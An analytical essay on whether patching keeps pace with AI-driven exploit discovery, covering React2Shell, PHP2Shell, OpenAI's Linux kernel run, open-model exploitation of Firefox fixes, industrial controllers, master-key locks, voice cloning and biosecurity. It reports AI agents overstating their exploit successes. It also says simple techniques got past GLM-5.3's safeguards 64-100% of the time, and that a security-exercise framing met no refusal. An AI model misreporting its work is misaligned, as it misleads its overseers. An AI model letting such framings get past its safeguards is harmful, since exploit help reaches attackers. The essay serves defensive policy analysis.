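
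## Can patching keep pace when AI finds and uses flaws?

Publishing flaws helped defenders partly because attackers needed time to turn an advisory into a working exploit, and administrators could install the patch in the meantime. AI models now do much of the work of developing exploits for attackers, but they can also find flaws and write patches for defenders.

### How long attackers take

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. It is negative if the attack came first. Some researchers count from the day the flaw became public instead.

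Mandiant, now part of Google, uses attacks it has tracked to calculate the average time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, then to five days in 2023. By Mandiant's 2026 report, it was below zero because so many attacks began before a patch existed.

Other sources give very different numbers. The public records that *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* corrected had a median of 298 days, which is too high because public databases often record an attack long after it began. Mandiant left 15 extreme cases out of its 2023 average, which would otherwise have been 47 days. Its average also includes zero-days, so it falls when attackers use more of them, even if nobody has become faster at turning a patch into an exploit. All these series cover only flaws that attackers eventually used, a few per cent of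 the total. Attackers have probably become faster, but the number of days depends heavily on the counting rules.

Organisations patch flaws much more slowly than the fastest attackers exploit them. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. At that pace, an attacker who needs five days to exploit a flaw will find most systems still exposed.

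In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with them that governments could no longer confine such AI capabilities to well-meaning users.

### React2Shell, day by day

React2Shell was a flaw in React Server Components, part of the React software for building websites. An attacker could run commands on a vulnerable server by sending it one specially made web request, without logging in.

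| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November | The researcher Lachlan Davidson reports the flaw to Meta, which created React |
| 3 December | React's developers publish an advisory and patches, and within hours Amazon sees groups linked to China attempting attacks |
| 4 December | A working proof of concept becomes public |
| 5 December | CISA lists the flaw as exploited, and Shadowserver counts about 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses |
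| 7 December | Shadowserver counts about 29,000 |
| 8 December | Shadowserver improves its scan and finds more than 165,000 |

React's developers fixed the flaw in four days, but website owners had almost no time to install the patch before attacks began. Amazon reported that many of the first attackers used scripts that did not work. The working proof of concept therefore did not start the attacks, but it probably helped more people join them. A better Shadowserver scan on 8 December showed that its counts for 5 and 7 December had missed most of the vulnerable addresses, so those counts are weak evidence of fast patching.

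In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 defended publishing exploits. He opened with React2Shell, writing that attackers used a public proof of concept against more than 50 organisations within hours. He still favoured publication, arguing that capable attackers write their own exploits anyway and that security companies can now give a published one to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. Rapid7 sells a product built on published exploits, so McKee has an interest in defending publication. His argument also depends on the victim having a security product that receives those rules.

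A hurried defence can cause damage too. On 5 December Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, changed its systems to block React2Shell attacks and accidentally took many of its customers' sites offline for about 25 minutes.

### How much AI finds and fixes

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. Between them the systems found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of these.

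These totals combine the work of seven systems, so no single system did as well. Each task was a piece of code that might contain several flaws or none, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams released their systems as open source, so defenders could use them without asking for access. FuzzingBrain, the project that later found the 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw, came out of this contest.

AI companies have since run larger efforts with stronger models. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, which Fasano and colleagues present as a head start over attackers, but that total doesn't show how many were fixed. Users are still exposed to a flaw that a partner has found but not fixed, and the head start ends when attackers get a model that can find it too.

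OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme works with the open-source maintainers who have to fix the flaws. They can discuss suspected flaws with security engineers, including some from the company Trail of Bits, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*. The participants include the Python and Go programming languages and the data-transfer tool cURL, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is a prominent critic of AI-generated reports. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) reports that in the first week, work on 19 projects turned up hundreds of bugs and led to 51 issues, of which developers had fixed 19.

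OpenAI's most detailed results come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. In mid-October 2026 its security team ran an unreleased model on the kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents chose the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Other agents triggered 1,724 of them on test machines in the next stage, which took 30 hours. Further agents then tried to write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

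They succeeded for 948 separate flaws and drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. An attacker needs some access to a computer before using a flaw of this type, so none of the 948 alone would let a stranger in from the internet. But attackers often combine such flaws with one that gives them that access.

The agents' claims still needed checking. In an early run they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI's researchers now review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

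When the scan and analysis finished after ten days, maintainers had added patches for 61 of the flaws to the main version of Linux and had prepared patches for another 43. A further 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, the other 545 flaws had not reached any of these stages. At a steady 104 patches every ten days, maintainers would need about three months to patch the flaws from this one scan. The true pace could be faster, since OpenAI was sending reports in stages, starting with the most serious.

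### Finding, fixing and installing

| Effort | Found | Fixed | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 54 of 70 planted flaws | 43 | Not part of the test |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Hundreds of bugs, 51 issues | 19 | Depends on each project's users |
| OpenAI's Linux run | 948 flaws in ten days | 61, with 43 more patches prepared | Depends on suppliers and owners of Linux machines |
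| PHP2Shell, October 2026 | Two flaws | Both, after about two months | Nearly half of affected organisations still exposed after a week |

Work builds up after flaws are found. A model can examine new code at any hour, but a maintainer has to understand a patch before accepting responsibility for it. Once the main version of Linux includes a patch, the companies that package Linux for servers, phones and other devices must release it before owners can install it.

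Administrators have to handle patches from all their software makers at once. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) covers Microsoft's monthly release for October 2026. Most of those fixes arrive in a few combined updates, but an update with more fixes changes more of the system and needs more testing. By November, some companies were blaming outages on the need to patch quickly, according to *AI #195*, an issue of AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

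### October 2026

Several serious flaws became public within a few days that month, and people online began to call it "Black October". Some of the incidents grouped under the name had little in common. Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software* lists both weak encryption keys at the Indian certificate company eMudhra and a data breach at a contractor for California's schools. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in reported flaws does not show an equal rise in successful attacks.

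The most important case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had identified some of the underlying mistakes in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. In early August 2026, Ryan Austin and others at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and their own expertise to build working exploits.

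Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same flaws. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* names Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Wiz used. This rediscovery shows that the flaws were becoming harder to keep secret.

PHP's developers spent weeks preparing the repair in private with outside companies. Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that they changed nearly 200 files and planned to release the patches on 22 October. Details leaked onto the discussion site Hacker News two days earlier, and the developers released the patches on 21 October instead. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but Amazon's decoy machines recorded an attempted attack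 on 17 October, four days before disclosure, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker learned the details.

Cloudflare turned on rules to block the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. It saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions soon afterwards. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. As of 24 October, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack.

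Two days later, the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw of the same type as OpenAI's 948 and taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in four countries. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains why the millions of attempts produced so few known break-ins. The exploit depends on how each server arranges its memory, so code written for one target rarely works on the next.

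Hacktron, a security firm, also reviewed the month's other flaws. CISA listed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, as exploited, but few details of successful attacks are public. One recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory repeats. Nobody has reported attacks on the GitLab flaw patched on 21 October. Attackers did exploit a flaw in Plex, a program for streaming one's own films and music, although its maker had released a fix in early August. A researcher published a write-up of the flaw on 16 October, and by the next day attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners on machines whose owners had not updated.

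Plex fits the older pattern in which publication helps attackers reach users who patch slowly. In Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*, Chuck Davis accepted that PHP2Shell and Brotli were real threats but objected to calling every critical flaw an emergency. He argued that a serious flaw is not urgent for an organisation that isn't exposed to it. A small team that treats every critical flaw as urgent may fix the dangerous one last.

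Even careful teams had trouble installing the right fix. Attackers targeted the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a volunteer project, through an earlier GitLab flaw. Alpine had tried to patch the flaw but mistakenly chose version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5. After the attack it installed a newer version but was still vulnerable, because its copy used a standard component without GitLab's repair. The number of machines exposed to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in a week, according to Wiz. The Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaw, and a week after the patch it was still investigating 354 of them. The owner of such a product may not know that it contains PHP, and usually has to wait for its maker to update it.

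### The role of open models

The best-documented AI work in October used closed models and was mostly done for defenders. Hacktron tried to adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to new targets with both open and closed models. The leading closed models succeeded in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Dream Research found signs that the firewall attackers had used AI tools but no direct evidence that AI had written their exploit. The public record therefore provides little evidence that open models caused the October attacks.

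An experiment published at the end of the month tested an open model, GLM-5.3, in an easier case. Mozilla publishes the corrected code for flaws in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model the fixes that were public when each of six Firefox versions came out and asked it to attack that version. It succeeded against all six. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

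The model had up to 48 hours for each version and finished its fastest attempt in 12. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Epoch AI researchers had spent more than $100,000 to reach that point, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and did not break in. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

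No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment, although the researchers described it to the model as a security exercise. Similarly, Fasano and colleagues found in tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

The Firefox result weakens Culp's case for publishing the patch without the exploit. If a downloadable model can work out the exploit from the patch in two days, withholding the proof of concept gives defenders much less extra time, and publishing the patch causes some of the harm that critics attributed to publishing exploits. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. They think even the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome now release may be too slow. But if repairs are kept private, fewer outsiders can check open-source code before it reaches users.

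For the hardest attacks, defenders still have a lead. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That gap is close to the upper end of AISI's estimate. Six months is enough time for PHP's developers to write a fix and for most websites to install it. Many firewalls, home servers and old devices will remain vulnerable for longer.

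### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has long defended open models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, he called the reaction against open weights "misguided open-weight fearmongering". A few weeks before the October wave, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of unusual harm. He expected such a release to cause more incidents, but not a sudden change in the scale of the danger. He added that events could prove his opponents' prediction wrong.

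After PHP2Shell, Lambert began to question this claim, first in a podcast with his colleague Florian Brand (*Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, 2026) and then in an essay on 30 October (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). In the essay, he largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and said he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for people who had not expected a turbulent period, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted one. He continued to reject stronger statements, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He also noted that the Firefox attack requires getting victims to visit the page, as well as an exploit.

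October was a poor test of his original claim, because closed models found the most important flaws and open models had trouble exploiting them. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was also a short test. WannaCry began 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and NotPetya began 74 days after. Attackers in 2026 may be faster, but a criminal group still has to learn a new tool and find a way to make money from it.

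Zvi Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same calm in *AI #192*, published on 29 October, a day before Lambert's essay. He wrote that there had been little damage because red teams and other well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far. He thought this was "borrowed time". Lambert and Mowshowitz agree about what had happened by the end of October but disagree about whether attackers will catch up before defenders finish the repairs.

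### Signs of a temporary or a lasting delay

If defenders are working through a stock of old mistakes, the delay in patching should be temporary. The clearest sign would be a drop in the number of new flaws found by running the same model on the Linux kernel every six months at the same cost. The number should fall as maintainers apply fixes, just as reports of old flaws fell in OpenBSD. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects such a decline, telling WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

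So far, however, stronger models find more flaws, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. If each new model finds as many flaws in the same code as the last one did, maintainers are not close to finding them all. It would also be a bad sign if programmers, who now write much of their code with AI, added new flaws as fast as the models removed old ones. Developers can catch some new flaws by running the models on code before they release it, so a fall in flaws less than a year old would be especially encouraging.

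The second measure is the share of known flaws that maintainers have fixed. Each month, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many flaws their programmes had reported, how many had a patch and how long the oldest unpatched flaw had waited. If the backlog grew even as companies paid for more maintainers, that would suggest that human review will keep limiting how fast flaws are fixed, unless maintainers come to trust automatic checks enough to accept patches without reading each one.

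Installing patches is the hardest of the three steps to speed up with a better model. Wiz found that nearly half of organisations were still exposed to PHP2Shell a week after the patch. Defenders would be catching up if that share fell well below this level for other major patches and most of the systems still exposed were not connected to the internet. Automatic updates could achieve this for browsers and ordinary servers. Delays would persist for equipment whose maker has closed, or whose owner cannot stop it to install an update or does not know what software it contains.

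## What if a harm cannot be patched?

Software makers could repair the flaws of October 2026 by changing some code, even if many users were slow to install the change. Other weaknesses have no such repair, or one so expensive that most people go without it. Publication can then help only if it contributes to some other defence. In the formula for open release, if publication contributes nothing to the defence, its net benefit is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when every attacker would have had the capability anyway. It also matters whether people can recover after a defence fails, because software security improved partly through a series of failures, and people can learn this way only if the failures are survivable.

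### Machines that nobody updates

Industrial controllers are small computers that open valves, run pumps and switch electrical equipment. Their owners often keep them for 20 years or more. Installing an update can mean stopping the plant, so an owner may wait for the next maintenance shutdown or never install it. Many older controllers also carry out any command that reaches them over the network, without requiring a password. As with WDigest in Windows, the maker designed them that way, and changing the design could break the equipment that sends the commands.

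In January 2012 Digital Bond, a consultancy specialising in industrial systems, presented Project Basecamp, in which researchers had attacked controllers from several leading makers. Digital Bond released some of the attacks as Metasploit modules. Dale Peterson, who ran the company, hoped to repeat the effect of Firesheep by making the attacks so easy that makers and owners would have to act. Ten years later, the security company Forescout listed 56 flaws in industrial equipment from ten makers and traced them to the same sort of insecure design. Makers whose customers replace their equipment every few decades evidently felt less pressure than the large websites had, although nobody knows how much worse the equipment would be without Project Basecamp.

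Publication helped owners defend the network around a controller. An engineer who knows that a controller accepts commands from anyone can disconnect it from the internet and allow commands only from the control room. This works without a patch, but a small water company may not have an engineer to do it.

Recovery from a cyberattack on industrial equipment depends on whether staff can run it by hand. In December 2015 attackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches themselves and restored the supply within hours. The attackers had also overwritten the built-in software of some communication devices, which the companies then had to replace. A chemical plant might not recover so easily. In 2017 intruders tampered with the controllers that shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency.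 They were discovered because the tampering set off a shutdown, but it could instead have left the plant without protection during an accident.

### The master key

People argued about publishing weaknesses in locks long before computers existed. Matt Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes a nineteenth-century lock inventor on doubts about whether it was right "to discuss so openly the security or insecurity of locks". Blaze reopened the argument in 2003, when he was a cryptologist at AT&T Labs and had begun to wonder whether methods for breaking codes would work on mechanical locks.

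Most front doors have a pin tumbler lock, which contains a row of spring-loaded metal pins, each cut into two pieces. The right key lifts every pin until the cuts line up, and the lock turns. In a building with a master key, the locksmith cuts some or all of the pins in two places, once for the tenant's key and once for the master. A key that matches the tenant's key at some pins and the master at others also opens the door, so someone with one working key can learn the master key one pin at a time. A lock with P pins and N possible heights for each has N^P possible keys, but an attacker needs at most P × N tests (Robinson, 2003, *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack*). With six pins and ten heights, that is 60 tests instead of a million.

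Blaze tried this, with the owners' permission, on systems from several manufacturers. It worked every time, within minutes, and left no sign of tampering.

Blaze had largely finished his research on copying master keys by September 2002 and did not know whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure assumes one maker who can write a patch, but, as Robinson explains, thousands of companies make lock systems, and fitting new locks to hundreds of doors takes time and money. Blaze sent a fact sheet to law enforcement agencies and showed the research to colleagues. A draft leaked onto the internet, and a New York Times reporter heard about the work. *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003), published on 23 January, describes how AT&T then alerted law enforcement agencies nationwide.

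*Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), a public fact sheet, suggested that owners who would not give up master keys use several small systems instead of one for the whole building, so that a copied master would open fewer doors. It also mentioned locks whose blank keys are hard to buy, but warned that this often gives only the appearance of protection.

In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) describes angry letters from locksmiths after he published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Most of the letters said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints cancelled each other out, but both can be true. A method can be common knowledge among locksmiths and some professional thieves, and publication can still give it to a dishonest tenant who would never have worked it out.

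Lloyd Seliber, who taught master-key classes for the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that he showed the technique to his students and that it had worked for 150 years. Marc Weber Tobias, who advised police on locks, told Schwartz that security managers had never heard of it. Yet when Tobias gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, the teenager made a working master key.

The locksmiths' better objection was about cost. Some two decades later, Blaze summarised it as the view that repairs would be a huge trouble and expense, so everyone was better off if nobody talked. He wrote that he could see the point, though he rejected it. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, made a related argument on a cryptography mailing list. He wrote that high-security locks that resist such attacks already existed, but that most users would not pay for them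 and the lock is rarely the easiest way in. He had once tested a Silicon Valley building that had a hand scanner and good locks, and got in with a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife.

This matched Seliber's experience. Harder-to-copy keys added only 1 to 2% to the cost of each door, but builders were often told to take the cheaper option.

Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, replied that customers had chosen badly because nobody had told them the risk. Some master-key designs are immune to Blaze's attack, and Schneier thought they were rare because locksmiths kept selling the flawed kind to uninformed customers. As evidence that secrecy had not kept the idea from criminals, he cited a thief who made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth A$1.5 million.

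After the publicity, many facility managers told Blaze that they would give up master keys or limit each one to a few doors. Locksmith Ledger's *The Case Against Master Keying* (2003) expressed dismay at the prospect of newspaper coverage, but advised locksmiths to set up separate systems for each floor and to stock high-security cylinders. Nobody counted how many owners actually changed their locks or how many thieves learned the method.

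Publication added little to the design of safer locks, which were already on sale, but it gave owners a reason to buy them. This probably mattered most for new buildings, where a better lock costs little extra. People in existing buildings gained less, but some could still protect themselves. Blaze says he makes friends in master-keyed flats switch to a lock that opens with only one key.

The harm was also limited in ways that harm from a software exploit is not. A thief needs a key and a door in the same building, and must start again at the next building, while an exploit for Heron works on unpatched servers all over the world. An owner who discovers a copied master key can change every lock, although the old locks stay exposed until they are replaced.

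### Familiar voices

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case reported in 2019 in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Voice cloning works because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. No update can remove this habit, and few people would want to lose it, because the voice is genuine on nearly every call.

Shevlane and Dafoe were sceptical that researchers should simply warn the public about convincing fakes. Constant suspicion is tiring, and people who learn to doubt what they hear may also doubt what is true. They also did not expect automatic detection to solve the problem. A system that caught fake voices on the telephone might have to monitor private calls, use a lot of computing power and interrupt some genuine conversations. The cost alone could stop anyone from installing it.

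Simple routines may work better against voice imitation. An employee who gets an urgent request for money can hang up and call back on a number the company already had. The company can require a second person to approve large payments, and a family can agree on a word that a caller must know. These routines don't rely on the sound of the voice, so they work however good the imitation is.

The most dependable defence against voice cloning doesn't require anyone to publish a model, because a public demonstration is enough to warn people that voices can be faked. Blaze had no such option, because explaining the weakness in enough detail for owners to judge it also told thieves how to use it. Open models may still help researchers who build detectors, and they have good uses, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it.

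If criminals can already get good voice-cloning models elsewhere, withholding one more would prevent little fraud. The marginal risk then comes from whatever the new model makes cheaper or more convincing. Companies can require all their staff to verify requests by calling back, but nobody can require this of a grandparent who hears what sounds like a grandchild asking for bail money. Victims can sometimes recover their money if the bank acts quickly. Others lose their savings, but one successful fraud does not endanger everyone else.

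### Biology

A pathogen can spread from its first victims to people who had no part in the original mistake. Dario Amodei made pathogens the main counterexample in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, a reply to the technology companies' open letter. He worries that sufficiently capable models may help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and supplied Covid-19 vaccines.

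A vaccine is like a patch in that it protects mainly those who receive it, but nobody can distribute one automatically overnight. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but producing enough doses and giving them to people took much longer. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

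Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think there are good places to stop an attack before that point. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI may make information easier to get, but argue that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill learned by doing. Governments can guard these steps. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that a company checks what a customer has asked for before making it. They also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials, using AI to assess new compounds, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

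The disagreement is largely about the facts. Amodei expects widely available materials to be enough, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the physical steps to remain difficult. Neither side offers measurements. Amodei writes that models "may" be able to do this and wants testing to settle the question. The essay does not estimate how many attackers the proposed controls would stop.

Screening DNA orders, like the AI controls that Kapoor and Narayanan distrust, also restricts who can obtain something, and a customer refused by one company can try another that does not check. Screening should still be easier to enforce, because there are far fewer DNA makers than people who can copy a file, and DNA makers ship a physical product. Governments could adopt screening and also restrict dangerous models.

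The best direct test of the know-how argument is a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site in mid-2025 and published in 2026. It assigned 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the others with ordinary internet sources. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 others (6.6%).

Such small numbers leave a lot of room for chance. By a standard approximate calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range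 of 0.74 to 2.62. They therefore could not rule out either no benefit or a more than doubled chance of success.

The trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan in one important respect, since more than nine in ten novices in both groups failed to finish. But it studied beginners, and in biology the attackers who gain most from publication, Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", might be people with some training and access to a laboratory. They would already have got past several of the barriers that stopped the novices.

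Later evidence about stronger models concerns this group more than novices. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product rather than a trial, and a company that favours controls on capable models has some interest in finding danger. Nobody appears to have repeated the randomised trial with 2026 models, so how much they would help a novice in a laboratory is unknown.

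Open release could be justified despite a real danger if it greatly helped people prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this holds for knowledge about making pathogens. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine, so learning more about an attack may not lead to a defence. They compare this with nuclear engineering, where knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. They accept that publication can be worthwhile when scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

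General models could also speed up the search for vaccines and drugs, and freely available weights would help laboratories that cannot pay for hosted services. However, the defenders who would need a model's most dangerous biological abilities are fewer and easier to identify than those who defend software. They include vaccine developers, public health laboratories and companies that screen DNA. Gated access could reach many of them, though it has not yet reached many software defenders. The expert tests that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would also work under gated access.

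Hosted access also lets a provider notice misuse, as Anthropic did in the biological-weapons case that CBS News reported. Monitoring can miss misuse, but a provider that notices it has time to act before anyone is infected.

A biological attack might show which protections were missing, as worms did in software, but only after an epidemic had begun. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence of safety before releasing a model with strong biological abilities, even if most releases would turn out to be harmless.

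Amodei says the mandatory safety tests he wants would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. The tests would need to be quicker than the 2025 trial, since developers were already selling newer models when its results appeared. They would also need to measure what both novices and trained people can do with a model.

He also mentions promising research, some of it by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, on "modular training strategies" that could make open-weight models safer. If such a method let a developer leave out dangerous biological knowledge, the developer could publish a model that repairs mail servers but is little help with a pathogen. Users could still try to train the missing knowledge back in, so testers would have to try the same thing before anyone released the weights.
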